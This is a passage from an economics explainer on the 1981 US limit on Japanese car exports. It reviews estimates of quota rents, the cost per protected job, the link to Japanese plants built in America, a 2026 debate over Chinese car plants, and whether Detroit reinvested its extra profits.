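|---|---|---|
| People who still buy a Japanese car | −$1.68 billion | −$1.68 billion |
| People who drop out | −$0.15 billion | −$0.15 billion |
| US Treasury | 0 | +$1.68 billion |
| Americans as a whole | −$1.83 billion | −$0.15 billion |

The table assumes that the Japanese makers collect all the rent and that other cars cost the same as before. In practice, Detroit can raise its prices too, and as Crandall argued, a fixed ceiling makes this safer than a tariff would. Americans bought about 6.2 million American cars in 1981, so an extra $100 on each would cost buyers $620 million. Unlike the quota rent, that money would go from one group of Americans to another.

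Between 1980 and 1984, the average list price of an American car rose 40 percent, from $6,407 to $8,950, while the estimated cost of labour and materials rose 20 percent (Krishna, Hogan and Swagel, 1994, *The Nonoptimality of Optimal Trade Policies*). These figures overstate the growth in profit per car because the cost estimates do not allow for a shift toward larger or better-equipped models. Krishna and colleagues also inferred from prices and costs that Japanese companies competed less aggressively from 1981 to 1983, and that both Japanese and American companies did so after 1983.

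European carmakers gained as well. Dinopoulos and Kreinin estimated in 1988 that the limit led them to raise their American prices by about a third. They put Americans' losses in 1984 at $3.4 billion to European companies and $2.4 billion to Japanese ones. Feenstra suggests in his 1995 survey of such research, *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy*, that European makers had less to fear from raising prices once the number of Japanese cars was fixed.

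### Better cars or just dearer ones

The average Japanese car sold in America cost $5,175 in 1980 and $8,153 in 1985, but the 1985 car was bigger, more powerful and better equipped. Feenstra tried to separate the rise in price from the improvement in quality in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (1988), and extended the analysis in *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (1993). The data covered the base version of every Japanese car model imported from 1979 to 1985, and included each model's price, weight, width, height, horsepower and transmission, and whether power steering and air conditioning were standard.

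Feenstra used a statistical method called hedonic regression, which compares many models to estimate how much each feature adds to the price. If a later car costs more and has more horsepower, the method attributes part of the increase to the horsepower. The remaining increase could be quota rent or ordinary inflation:

price of a car = ordinary price of its features that year + quota rent

To separate these, Feenstra compared Japanese cars with Japanese pickup trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff but no limit on numbers. He assumed that, without trade barriers, the prices of cars and trucks with unchanged features would have risen by the same percentage. He counted any increase in car prices beyond that as quota rent. The rent came to $434 a car in 1981, $707 in 1982, $1,085 in 1983 and $1,096 in 1984. In 1985, when the ceiling rose to 2.3 million cars, the estimate was $256 and statistically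 indistinguishable from zero.

The trucks are an imperfect comparison because the limit on cars affected them too. Toyota was short of cars, so it hired managers to sell trucks to companies and state governments, and rewarded dealers who sold many. If frustrated car buyers who bought trucks instead pushed up truck prices, the true quota rent was higher than Feenstra's estimates.

Feenstra's figures imply that better features and quota rent explain the whole price increase between 1980 and 1984. The average car cost $2,343 more in 1984. Better features account for $1,371 and quota rent for $1,096, which add up to slightly more than the total because the estimates are approximate. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Prices of Japanese Car Imports*, divides the increase up to 1985 into $1,650 for quality, $1,100 for quota rent and $150 for the rise that would have happened under free trade. That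 rent is about the same as Feenstra's estimate for 1984 but much higher than the one for 1985.

A limit on the number of cars encourages makers to sell better ones because it adds roughly the same dollar amount to the price of every car. An extra $1,000 raises the price of a $5,000 car by 20 percent and a $10,000 car by 10 percent, so the expensive car becomes a relatively better buy. A percentage tariff raises both prices in proportion, so it does not have this effect. Lincicome noted that makers also had a reason to fill their quotas with expensive models.

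The evidence is consistent with Japanese carmakers responding to the limit by exporting higher-quality cars. Feenstra's index of car quality rose by 7.4 percent in the first year of the limit, compared with 1.3 percent the year before, and by 25 percent over five years. Only one year without the limit is available for comparison, but Japanese trucks, which were subject to a tariff instead, showed no clear upgrading. Sales grew most between 1979 and 1982 for large models such as the Nissan Maxima, the Toyota Cressida and the Mazda 626, which had the lowest gas mileage among the Japanese imports, according to Macmillan's *U.S. Imports of Japanese Autos*. Toyota's American sales company reviewed which models to sell with its limited supply and promoted a redesigned Celica until it was as profitable as the Cressida.

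The limit pushed Japanese companies toward the larger, more expensive cars on which Detroit had long made its money. Honda introduced its luxury brand Acura in 1986, and Toyota and Nissan followed with Lexus and Infiniti in 1989. The limit only partly explains these brands. By 1989 Japanese exports were well below the limit, and the yen had roughly doubled against the dollar since 1985, which made it harder to profit from cheap cars built in Japan.

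Buyers got better-equipped cars for the higher prices, but not full value, because some would have preferred a plainer car at a lower price. Feenstra estimated that a quarter to a third of the value of the upgrading was wasted in most years, including about $500 of the $1,608 per car spent on better features in 1985. Adding that $500 to a quota rent of about $1,000 gives a loss of $1,500 per car, or $2.7 billion a year on 1.8 million cars. The two amounts come from different years, but the figures for 1984 alone give a similar loss of about $1,460 per car.

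### A model of the market without the limit

Feenstra's estimates do not show how much Detroit gained. Measuring that gain requires estimating what people would have bought, and what every company would have charged, without the limit. Berry and colleagues wanted to test a new idea in trade theory, that a country might gain from restricting trade in an industry dominated by a few large companies because profits would shift from foreign companies to its own.

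Their data covered the cars sold in America from 1971 to 1990, with 2,217 combinations of model and year. The method had four steps:

1. **What buyers want.** Each person chooses the car that suits them best, or no new car at all. People differ in how much they value size, power, air conditioning and fuel economy, and richer people care less about price. The model can therefore predict that someone who gives up a small Toyota is more likely to choose a small Ford than a Cadillac.
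2. **What cars cost to make.** Each company sets its prices to earn the most it can, given its rivals' prices. If buyers would easily switch to another car, the company can add little to its cost. Berry and colleagues could therefore use the prices and buyers' preferences to estimate costs.
3. **How much the limit adds.** They treated the limit as a hidden tax on each Japanese car and estimated its size for every year.
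4. **What happens without it.** They removed the hidden tax and calculated new prices, sales and profits for every company.

The pricing step can be written as

price of a Japanese car = cost + usual markup + hidden tax

The results for individual years look very different from Feenstra's:

| Year from April | Imports as a share of the full allowance | Quota rent per car (Feenstra) | Hidden tax per car (Berry and colleagues) |
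|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 100% | $434 | −$85 |
| 1982 | 100% | $707 | −$22 |
| 1983 | 101% | $1,085 | $1 |
| 1984 | 101% | $1,096 | $403 |
| 1985 | 104% | $256 | $361 |
| 1986 | 101% | | $675 |
| 1987 | 95% | | $1,558 |
| 1988 | 84% | | $1,490 |
| 1989 | 80% | | $1,277 |
| 1990 | 76% | | $1,063 |

The full allowance adds utility vehicles and shipments to Puerto Rico to the main ceiling. Berry and colleagues' estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero only from 1986 on.

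In the version published in 1999, the limit cost buyers about $13 billion and raised American carmakers' profits by about $10 billion, for a national loss of about $3 billion. The standard error of that loss, a measure of its uncertainty, was $7.5 billion, so a loss of $18 billion or a gain of $12 billion would also be roughly consistent with the data. Prices of Japanese cars rose substantially and those of American cars only a little, but Detroit sold many more cars.

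An earlier draft, which Feenstra's survey describes, gave larger totals for 1984 to 1990, with buyers losing $18 billion and American companies gaining $16 billion. It estimated that a tariff that cut imports by the same amount would have raised $14.5 billion for the Treasury. In the draft, the profits of Japanese companies, Detroit's main rivals, fell only slightly because higher prices almost made up for lost sales. In Rysman's summary of the published version, those profits rose.

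### Which years are right

The strangest result is that the hidden tax was near zero while Japan was filling its allowance and highest after imports had fallen below it. *Japanese exchange rates, export restraints, and auto prices in the 1980s* (Aizcorbe, 2007) offers evidence against a large effect in the later years. When a limit fixes the number of Japanese cars, small changes in the yen should not affect the prices of American cars, because the number of cars and buyers' demand determine the price. When the limit has no effect, a stronger yen makes Japanese cars more expensive, and some buyers switch to American cars, which raises their prices too.

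Aizcorbe tested whether the limit was restricting sales of Japanese cars, using the prices people actually paid for 61 kinds of American cars. After 1986, a stronger yen was associated with higher prices for 43 of them, and the effect was statistically significant for 27. It was strongest for small cars, which competed most closely with Japanese ones. Aizcorbe concluded that the limit was no longer restricting sales. The results for the years before 1986 were inconclusive but consistent with the limit restricting sales then.

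The yen may also explain the odd pattern in the hidden tax. Berry and colleagues found that exchange rates had almost no effect on the dollar cost of a Japanese car, a result they called somewhat surprising but that held up in other versions of the model. If the finding is wrong, the model overestimates the cost of Japanese cars when the yen is weak and underestimates it when the yen is strong. Quota rent could then have looked like an ordinary cost in the early 1980s, when the yen was weak, and higher costs could have looked like a hidden tax after the yen doubled.

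In the draft, at least $9 billion of American companies' estimated $16 billion gain came from 1987 to 1989, when they gained $3 billion to $5 billion a year. If the limit had little effect in those years, both the gain to Detroit and the loss to buyers were much smaller.

The limit could still have had some effect after 1986, because each company had its own quota and one could have been short of cars while others had quota to spare. Using a survey of household spending, Goldberg found that the limit raised prices by about $1,000 a car in 1983 and 1984, had no effect in 1985 and 1986, and restricted sales again in 1987. Goldberg's results for 1983 and 1984 agree with Feenstra's. Together with the full quotas and Toyota's shortage of cars, both sets of results make it more likely than not that the limit raised prices substantially in those two years.

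Goldberg also found that Detroit's sales rose by less than Japanese sales fell, because some buyers chose German cars and people with lower incomes gave up on buying a new car. The limit therefore helped American car production less than one would expect from the drop in imports.

### What each job cost

Several studies divide the cost of the limit by the number of American jobs it protected. The results are hard to compare because the studies do not count the same costs:

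| Study | Period | Cost counted | Jobs protected | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinopoulos and Kreinin | 1982 | About $4 billion lost by the country | 22,358 | About $180,000 |
| *The cost of the voluntary export restraint* | 1981–84 | $8.9 billion lost by buyers | 29,000 | $334,000 |

Dinopoulos and Kreinin counted what the country lost in a single year, most of it in higher payments to Japanese and European companies. *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports*, an academic study of the limit's first four years, instead counted everything that buyers lost, including the money that went to Detroit. Its totals come to about $307,000 per job over the four years, or roughly $80,000 a year if each job lasted the whole time.

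That study put American carmakers' gain at $403 million, compared with about $10 billion in the published estimate of Berry and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because the smaller figure stops in 1984, before the years in which Berry and colleagues found the largest effects.

*Vers under Imperfect Competition and Foreign Direct Investment*, which models the whole economy, puts the cost at more than $200,000 per car job. The estimate is lower when new domestic companies can enter the market and compete away some of the quota rent. In a report for the Federal Trade Commission, Tarr gives a figure of about $120,000 a year, but it covers three protected industries rather than cars alone. It divides a cost of $21 billion in 1984 by 174,000 jobs.

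All these figures are well above the roughly $19,000 a year that a car assembler earned when the limit began. Most are also above the $25,000 to $100,000 per job that Treasury Secretary Miller forecast in 1980. But the cost per job measures the limit only as a way of protecting employment. It leaves out some of the harm layoffs do to families and towns, and any jobs lost elsewhere because car buyers had less to spend on other things.

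### Whether the country gained

None of these studies estimates that the limit made the United States better off overall. Berry and colleagues come closest, since a gain is within their margin of error, but their best estimate is a loss. King and Vaughn claim a national gain in American Compass' *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*. Their claim depends on the value of the factories that Japanese companies built in America.

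The evidence that a tariff would have been better is stronger. Atsumi cites a 1999 estimate by Berry and colleagues that replacing the limit with a tariff would have left the United States about $8.3 billion better off, mostly because the Treasury would have collected the money that went to Japanese companies. The standard error was also about $8.3 billion, so even this gain is uncertain.

The best tariff may not have beaten free trade by much. Using a simpler model, Avinash Dixit calculated in 1988 that the best trade policy would have left the country between $17 million and $300 million better off than the ordinary 2.9 percent tariff. Dixit treated all American cars as interchangeable with one another, and did the same for Japanese cars. When Krishna and colleagues allowed for differences such as those between a Chevrolet and a Lincoln, the best policy changed from taxing Japanese cars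 to subsidising them. They also found that following Dixit's advice could leave the country worse off if their own model was right.

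## Did the export limit bring Japanese car plants to America?

King and Vaughn of American Compass credit the export limit with eight assembly plants, more than 300 other factories and over 100,000 jobs within a decade. But Honda and Nissan had announced their American plants more than a year before the limit began.

| Plant | Announced | First vehicle | Early yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, Marysville, Ohio | January 1980 | November 1982 | 150,000 cars |
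| Nissan, Smyrna, Tennessee | April 1980 | Truck June 1983, car March 1985 | 120,000 trucks |
| Toyota and General Motors, Fremont, California | 1983 | 1984 | 250,000 cars |
| Mazda, Flat Rock, Michigan | 1984 | September 1987 | 240,000 cars |
| Mitsubishi and Chrysler, Normal, Illinois | 1985 | Autumn 1988 | 240,000 cars |
| Toyota, Georgetown, Kentucky | 1985 | Mid-1988 | 200,000 cars |
| Subaru and Isuzu, Lafayette, Indiana | 1986 | 1989 | 120,000 vehicles |

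The production dates and capacities of the last five plants come from GAO's *Foreign Investment* (1988), which gives planned dates for the last three.

Honda took 34 months from announcing its plant to building its first car there. A company that announced a plant on the day the limit began, and built it just as fast, would have opened it in March 1984, the month in which Japan's trade minister had promised to end the limit. The limit therefore gave companies little reason to build unless they expected it to last longer or to be followed by something harsher.

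### Why Honda and Nissan came first

Honda traces its plant to 1974, when it studied building motorcycles in America and shelved the idea over doubts about quality and profit. By 1975 the Civic was selling so well that the board discussed a second car line in Japan. Kiyoshi Kawashima, the president, did not want to fight larger rivals at home and preferred to "take a chance in America". In October 1977 the company announced a motorcycle plant in Ohio and said it intended to build cars next door if all went well.

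Honda's managers in America had argued against the project because they thought American-made cars were badly built, and they wanted more imports from Japan instead. Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, was more encouraging. He told Honda's Masami Suzuki that he drove an Accord to work, and he helped arrange for Suzuki to visit a Ford plant.

Most of these are ordinary business reasons, but Honda also expected import restrictions. By its own account, selling more Civics in America would require "countermeasures against the future import regulations". The company began studying car production in November 1975, three months after the Treasury opened its dumping inquiry, though its account does not link the two. A company history is likely to play up foresight and goodwill, so Honda's admission that it feared trade barriers is fairly credible.

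Nissan announced its decision to build an American plant in April 1980 and broke ground the following February, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan trucks from hills of Tennessee*. The plant at first built only pickup trucks, which the export limit never covered. In May 1984 the company said it would also build the Sentra, a small car, and Nissan dates the first one to March 1985. Honda added a second line at Marysville in April 1986. The limit explains these additions better than it explains the original decisions to build plants, because cars built in America did not count toward the quota.

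### The limit, the threat, the yen and the customers

The threat of protection was already serious in 1980. Nanto and Elwell list a House bill that would have limited imports to 10 percent of the market, or about a million cars, and other bills meant to attract foreign factories. That summer Miller told President Carter that Toyota had committed to build in America if a study found that a plant would be profitable.

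In March 1982, almost a year after the limit began, Toyota was still studying whether to build cars in America. The House passed its first local-content bill that December, and Toyota's venture with General Motors followed in 1983. The bill would have hurt Toyota much more than the limit did, because it would have required a company of Toyota's size to build most of the cars it sold in America there. The sequence suggests that the threat of a harsher law influenced Toyota more than the limit did, although other things could have changed its mind in the meantime.

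The limit may have mattered more to smaller companies. Each company's quota depended on its past exports, so companies that had exported few cars had little room to grow. Mazda, Mitsubishi, Subaru and Isuzu could get around their small quotas by building cars in America.

The yen roughly doubled against the dollar after 1985, so a car that had cost $5,000 to build in Japan would have cost about $10,000. Built in America with half of its costs in dollars, the same car would have cost about $7,500. The yen's rise gave Japanese companies a strong reason to build in America, but it came too late to explain the first four plants in the table. It fits Toyota's Kentucky plant, the Subaru and Isuzu plant, and the expansion that Honda announced in 1987. By then imports were falling below the ceiling, so the limit was a weak reason to build.

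Even without a trade dispute, Japanese companies would also have had reasons to build near their customers. GAO noted that sales in Japan were approaching saturation while the American market was still growing for Japanese makers. A local plant also protected them against exchange-rate swings in either direction. WardsAuto points out that Honda was then barely the fifth-largest Japanese carmaker, but it sold 353,000 cars in America in 1979. That was more than twice the planned capacity of the Ohio plant.

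### Volkswagen in Pennsylvania

Volkswagen opened its plant in Westmoreland, Pennsylvania, in 1978, although no export limit restricted German cars, so a foreign carmaker could decide to build in America without one. But Volkswagen had also faced the threat of dumping duties. It decided to build around 1976, during or just after the Treasury's dumping inquiry, in which the alleged margins were highest for West Germany.

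Volkswagen's American plant did badly. Healey wrote in *Honda's U.S. factory* that Volkswagen was still "struggling to get it right" when Honda announced its own plant. In 1986 Volkswagen built 84,398 cars in a factory designed for 225,000, and in November 1987 it said it would close the factory. Honda built 238,000 cars in Ohio in 1986 and was expanding. A trade barrier can persuade a company to open a factory, but the factory survives only if people want its cars. Japanese investment continued after the limit ended, probably more because the cars were successful than because of the limit.

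### Building to get past a barrier

Economists call it tariff-jumping when a company builds inside a country to avoid that country's import barriers, which may be quotas as well as tariffs. The company builds if

profit on local production − yearly cost of the factory > profit on the exports it would replace

Suppose a Japanese company earns $600 on each car it exports and $500 on each car it builds in America, before paying for the factory. It could sell 100,000 more cars a year than its quota allows. A factory costs $250 million, or $25 million a year in interest at 10 percent.

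| Situation | Yearly profit from exporting 100,000 more cars | Yearly profit from building them in America |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | $60 million | $25 million |
| Export limit | $0 | $25 million |
| No limit, stronger yen, factory already built | $20 million | $30 million |

The limit leads the company to build cars in America instead of exporting them. In the last row, the stronger yen adds $400 to the cost of an exported car and $200 to the cost of an American-built one, half of whose parts come from Japan. The company has already paid for the factory, so that cost no longer affects its choice, and it keeps building in America even after the limit ends.

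Donald Boudreaux doubts that a temporary limit could explain a factory built to last for decades. A partial answer is that the limit could have started the investment and a stronger yen could have sustained it. But a company would have started building only if it expected the limit to last long enough for the factory to pay for itself.

### Building to calm the pressure

A company may also build a plant where no barrier exists, in the hope of preventing one. Jagdish Bhagwati set out this idea in 1985 and later developed it with Richard Brecher, Elias Dinopoulos, T. N. Srinivasan and Kar-yiu Wong. They called it quid pro quo investment. The company accepts lower profits now because jobs in the importing country may win over its politicians, unions or towns. It pays to build if

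profit given up by building < fall in the chance of a barrier × loss if the barrier comes

In the example above, a company that builds a plant when there is no export limit gives up $35 million a year. Suppose a severe quota would cost all Japanese carmakers together $300 million a year, and the plant reduces the chance of one from 50 to 35 percent. The industry saves an expected $45 million a year, so the plant is worth building for the industry. But if the company that builds it would bear only a fifth of the quota's cost, it saves an expected $9 million, less than the $35 million it gives up, and would rather let a competitor build. Dinopoulos (1989), in *Quid Pro Quo Foreign Investment*, showed that this free-rider problem can prevent such investment altogether.

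The problem may have been smaller in Japan, where the trade ministry and business groups could coordinate companies. *Protectionist Threats and Foreign Direct Investment* (Blonigen and Feenstra, 1997) cites a ministry survey in which many companies that invested abroad between 1980 and 1986 gave "avoiding trade friction" as a reason. It also notes that Japanese carmakers promised to expand their American plants in June 1995, when Washington threatened prohibitive tariffs on Japanese luxury cars.

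A threatened company can have a third motive for building a plant, as insurance against a barrier it expects. Opening a car plant takes years, so a company that waits for the barrier may lose much of its market before its plant is ready. To outsiders, this can look the same as a quid pro quo investment, which a company makes in the hope of preventing the barrier.

### Tests on Japanese companies

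Paul Azrak and Kevin Wynne ran an early test using 58 quarterly figures for total Japanese manufacturing investment in the United States. They found modest evidence that investment rose when American dumping cases were more likely to succeed. Because the figures combined all industries, Azrak and Wynne could not tell whether the threatened industries were the ones investing. They also did not separate the threat of protection from protection already in place.

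Blonigen and Feenstra studied 299 manufacturing industries from 1981 to 1988, in two steps:

1. They estimated the chance that an escape-clause or dumping case against Japan would succeed in each industry and year, using factors such as import growth, union membership and earlier cases.
2. They tested whether a higher chance in one year led to more Japanese investments in the next, allowing for the exchange rate, research spending and protection already in place.

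For new plants, expansions and joint ventures, they found:

| Change | Increase in expected number of investments |
|---|---|
| Protection goes from absent to in place | 53% |
| Chance of escape-clause protection rises from 5 to 10% | About 32% |
| Chance of dumping duties rises from 5 to 10% | About 30% |

The first result supports tariff-jumping. The other two mean that the threat of protection alone, including the threat of a dumping duty, could attract factories. Takeovers of American companies responded much less clearly. This fits a political motive, since buying an American company is unlikely to create goodwill in its industry. The number of investments also rose when the yen strengthened, by an estimated 15 percent or so for each 10-yen fall in the price of a dollar.

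Blonigen and Feenstra then asked whether investment made protection less likely. New plants and similar investments lowered the chance of escape-clause protection a year later but were associated with a higher chance three years later, which is hard to explain. Investment did not reduce the threat of dumping duties, which politicians have less say over.

These results make it plausible that protection and the threat of it brought Japanese car plants to America, but they are weak evidence about any particular plant. The study starts in 1981, after Honda and Nissan had decided to build American plants, and it counts a small parts workshop and a huge car factory as one investment each. The escape-clause estimates depend on only about ten successful findings, mostly in steel and footwear. One of these is the 1980 car case, which the petitioners lost but Blonigen and Feenstra count as a success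 because the export limit followed.

The export limit cannot have caused the first two plants, though it probably made them larger. The limit, the fear of stricter laws and, later, the strong yen may all have sped up some of the plants that followed.

### Jobs gained and jobs lost

American Compass counts 26,600 new assembly jobs, and 101,700 jobs by 1991 as Japanese companies moved more of their parts and materials production to America. These are gross figures, so they don't subtract any jobs lost in Michigan when an Accord built in Ohio replaces a Chevrolet built there.

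GAO therefore estimated the net effect for 1990, when it expected the transplants to build 1.8 million vehicles. The transplants needed fewer workers per car than Detroit did, and they bought about half of their parts in America, compared with 83 percent for the Big Three. For every 200,000 cars, a Japanese-run plant would support 12,466 jobs in assembly and supply, and a Big Three plant 20,511. As 1.8 million is nine times 200,000,

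net jobs = 9 × (12,466 − *d* × 20,511)

where *d* is the share of transplant cars that replace Detroit's cars rather than imports. If *d* is zero, the country gains 112,000 jobs. It breaks even when *d* is about 61 percent, and it loses 72,000 jobs if every transplant car replaces one of Detroit's.

Nobody had a good measure of *d*. The UAW assumed it was 100 percent, and assumed much lower use of American parts, to show how large the loss could be. GAO later published estimates for 1988 in *Comments on Effects on U.S. Employment in 1988 of Japanese-Affiliated Automakers' Production* (1989) and for 1989 in *Foreign Investment* (1990). The highest estimate by an independent scholar is in *Japanese Auto Transplants and the U.S. Automobile Industry* by Howes (1993), a former UAW analyst.

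| Estimate | Year it applies to | Share replacing Detroit's cars | Net jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAW (1986) | 1990 | 100% | −200,000 |
| GAO (1988) | 1990 | 85% | −45,000 |
| GAO (1988) | 1990 | 0% | +112,000 |
| GAO (1989) | 1988 | 75% | −25,000 |
| GAO (1990) | 1989 | 68% | −11,000 |
| Howes | Mid-1990s | Very high | −158,000 |

Robert Lawrence, an economist who welcomed the plants, put the share at 45 percent. Combined with GAO's other assumptions for 1990, his figure gives a gain of about 29,000 jobs. GAO's estimated job loss shrank between 1988 and 1989, partly because the plants raised the American share of their parts from 38 to 50 percent.

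These estimates assume that, without the plants, Japan would still have limited its exports. Some people who bought an Ohio-built Accord would then have bought an American-brand car instead. Judging the limit requires a comparison with a world in which Japan could export freely, where many of those people would have bought an Accord made in Japan. So even if the plants took jobs from Detroit, the limit may have created jobs by replacing imports with American-built cars. Those jobs count as a benefit of the limit only at plants that would not have opened without it.

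### Whom the plants helped

The people who got the jobs were paid fairly well. In 1987 an assembler with 12 to 18 months' experience earned $12.65 an hour at Honda and $12.20 at Nissan, compared with $12.82 at the Big Three. The joint venture in California paid $13.94. Total labour costs were still lower at the transplants because their workers were young, so the companies spent less on health insurance and paid few pensions. Howes objected that this advantage had nothing to do with making better cars.

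Some of the supply work went to American companies. Honda had 119 suppliers in America, of which 28 were Japanese-owned or joint ventures. But Japanese parts makers followed the carmakers. By August 1987 there were 104 in the country, almost twice as many as in early 1984. Howes expected engines, other core parts and most design to stay in Japan.

The UAW got the plants it had demanded and represented workers at Mazda and at the Toyota and General Motors venture, but not at Honda or Nissan. The Tennessee Encyclopedia lists the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars contracts that make workers pay union dues, among Nissan's reasons for choosing Tennessee. Because the companies chose places without unionised car workers, Blonigen and Feenstra infer that they were not trying to appease labour. The companies may have been courting Congress and state governments instead.

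States competed for the plants with subsidies, as GAO told Congress in *Foreign Direct Investment in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (1988). Ohio's governor, James Rhodes, offered Honda its site for free, though Honda says it insisted on paying the market price. Howes wanted to stop states from bidding against one another, since a plant that is worth a subsidy to Ohio may not increase national employment.

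The plants let Detroit's Japanese rivals build cars inside the protected American market. Foreign companies' share of that market, counting their American-built cars, rose from 24 percent in 1984 to 33 percent in 1987. Howes therefore wanted a single limit of 3.9 million vehicles a year on imports and foreign companies' American-built vehicles combined. But the Big Three had a stake in four of the seven ventures, either directly or through their shares in Mazda and Isuzu.

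### The 2026 debate over Chinese plants

On 11 September 2026, President Donald Trump said in a Fox News interview that he would be "okay" with a Chinese company building cars in the United States. AsiaOne's *Trump says he would be OK with China building cars in US* (2026) reported widespread opposition from lawmakers and carmakers. Chi's *US' open door for Chinese automakers little more than a verbal gesture* (2026) reported that Trump gave Japan as the precedent, saying its companies "hire our people", but still rejected imports from China and cars from Chinese plants in Mexico.

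A week later, six trade groups whose members include General Motors, Ford and Toyota wrote to the administration, asking it to ban Chinese companies from selling, importing or building cars in the United States. *特朗普喊建厂，底特律喊“堵死”，谁唱红脸谁唱白脸？* (Roomy, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Ifeng, describes their letter. Combined tariffs on a Chinese car can exceed 137.5 percent, and the Commerce Department restricts internet-connected cars and car software linked to China. The research firm Mobility Global thinks Chinese companies could sell up to 1.7 million cars a year by 2038, about 11 percent of the market, if Washington relaxed the rules.

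Trump's offer has no formal policy behind it. Zhang Xiang, an industry official quoted in China's state-run *Global Times*, said that a factory would take three or four years to build, and Washington might change its policy by then. Honda took a similar risk in 1980, but it already had a large American business to protect. Trump also argues that high tariffs on imported vehicles are bringing car plants to America. Kiely (2026) found in *FactChecking Trump's Auto Plants Claims* that he often makes false or unsupported claims about such plants.

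The comparison with Japan fails in several ways:

- **Existing sales.** Japanese companies had more than a fifth of the American market in 1980, so their plants could replace imports. Chinese brands have almost no American sales. Their cars would mostly replace those of companies already there, and Roomy expects Nissan, Hyundai and Toyota to suffer first.
- **The barrier.** A Japanese company escaped the export limit by building in Ohio. Moving assembly to Ohio would not by itself satisfy rules about Chinese software, and the ban that the industry wants would cover American-built cars too.
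- **Parts.** The trade groups' main argument is that Chinese carmakers would bring a wholly Chinese supply chain. On GAO's old figures, a plant that bought no American parts would cost jobs if more than about 12 percent of its cars replaced Detroit's. Japanese companies also started with mostly imported parts, however, and used more American ones over time.
- **Technology.** Roomy argues that Chinese companies lead in batteries, software and driver assistance all at once, an advantage that Japanese companies never had.
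- **Security.** Japan was a military ally, so few people in 1980 worried about what its cars might record or transmit.

In 1981 the UAW wanted Toyota to build in America. Toyota now belongs to the trade groups that want to keep Chinese plants out. *Endogenous protection, foreign direct investment and protection-building trade* (Blonigen and Ohno, 1998) models a similar case, in which a foreign company that produces inside a country tries to increase the pressure for protection there. Once the company has its own plant, a barrier mainly hurts its rivals.

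## Did protection help Detroit catch up?

The UAW and Ford asked for a limit on imports so that Detroit could retool, and the limit's defenders say it did. According to their breathing-space argument, a limit lets American companies sell more cars at higher prices and spend the extra profit on new models and better factories, so that they can compete once the limit ends.

Extra profit does not always lead to extra investment. A company that can borrow at 10 percent will build a factory that earns 15 percent whether or not it has had a good year. The extra profit makes a difference if lenders have turned the company away and it spends the money on its car business rather than on dividends, wages or other businesses.

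Temporary protection has sometimes been followed by recovery. *The Effectiveness of Escape Clause Relief in Promoting Adjustment to Import Competition* (Golding, 1982) examined five American industries that won protection between 1955 and 1961. The carpet, sheet glass and stainless steel cutlery industries shrank, and more than half the firms in each left the industry. Watchmaking partly modernised, but only one of the seven companies that had backed the petition for protection stayed in the business. Bicycle makers invested and became more competitive. Golding thought protection had probably encouraged them, but the baby boom and new styles of bicycle had also raised demand.

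### Where the money went

McElroy, Creamer and Markman collected figures for the ITC from the six main carmakers with American factories. *The Internationalization of the Automobile Industry* (1985) gives the amounts in billions of dollars.

| Year | Profit or loss on American operations | Plant and equipment | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | −0.4 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1980 | −4.7 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
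| 1981 | −2.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| 1982 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 1983 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 1984 | about 10 | | |

Spending on plant and equipment peaked in the year the limit began and fell by a third over the next two years. McElroy and colleagues explain that the companies had done much of their retooling before 1982, as they switched many models to front-wheel drive. Ford's Escort, Chrysler's K-cars and General Motors' J-cars all appeared too early for the limit to have paid for them. The companies had also borrowed heavily for this work and were probably reluctant to borrow more. Still, the industry's long-term debt in 1981 was about 24 percent of shareholders' equity, slightly below the average for manufacturers. Chrysler needed federal loan guarantees, but General Motors and Ford could raise money.

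Investment rose sharply in 1984 and 1985. By Crandall's figures, inflation-adjusted investment was higher in 1985 than in any year since at least 1970, and the limit may have supplied 33 to 45 percent of the industry's cash flow in those two years. A new model takes three to five years to develop, so the breathing-space argument predicts a delayed rise. But the economic recovery had also raised profits, and some of the new spending was by Japanese companies on their American plants. Two of Detroit's biggest successes of the decade, Chrysler's minivan and Ford's Taurus, went on sale in 1983 and 1985, but both companies had begun work on them before the limit.

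By 1985, the carmakers also had money for other things, so a shortage of it was clearly not what kept them from building better cars. General Motors bought Electronic Data Systems, a computer services company, in 1984 and Hughes Aircraft in 1985. Together they cost more than $5 billion, about as much as all six carmakers had spent on plant and equipment in 1983. Chrysler paid $637 million for Gulfstream, which makes business jets, and Ford announced that it would buy back $1 billion of its own shares. General Motors said its purchases would bring technology useful for cars, but Time's *Ross Perot* describes them as expensive additions that the company never integrated and that distracted its executives while Toyota and Honda were expanding in America.

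Some of the profit went to executives and workers. The consumer advocate Nader reported in *Huge Bonuses for Auto Execs* that the top two executives at General Motors and the top two at Ford received a total of $4.53 million in 1983, more than half of it in bonuses. The sum was small beside the companies' profits, but Owen Bieber, the UAW's new president, warned that the payments would make union members more demanding in the next contract talks. According to Crandall, the 1984 contracts restored a large share of what workers had conceded in the recession. McElroy and colleagues considered the same raises moderate compared with earlier ones. Car workers' hourly pay and benefits were 49 percent above the manufacturing average in 1979, 62 percent in 1980 and 54 percent in 1985. The premium was highest before the limit began, and the limit may have slowed its decline.

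### Did factories become more efficient?

King and Vaughn of American Compass offer a figure in the limit's favour: in 1989 American carmakers needed 25 percent less labour to build a car than in 1979. That is productivity growth of about 3 percent a year. To judge the limit, one has to know how fast productivity would have grown anyway. Crandall estimated this from data for 1960 to 1985:

log(productivity) = 2.74 + 0.285 × log(capacity use) + 0.031 × years − 0.008 × limit

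Here "limit" is 1 from 1981 to 1985 and 0 in earlier years. Productivity grew by about 3.1 percent a year throughout the period, and by about 2.8 percent more when factories were 10 percent busier. The growth that King and Vaughn credit to the limit is no faster than the old trend. The last term puts productivity 0.8 percent below the expected level while the limit was in force, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The estimate is imprecise, and the effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of about 3.5 percent. The data also end before the investments of 1984 and 1985 could have had much effect.

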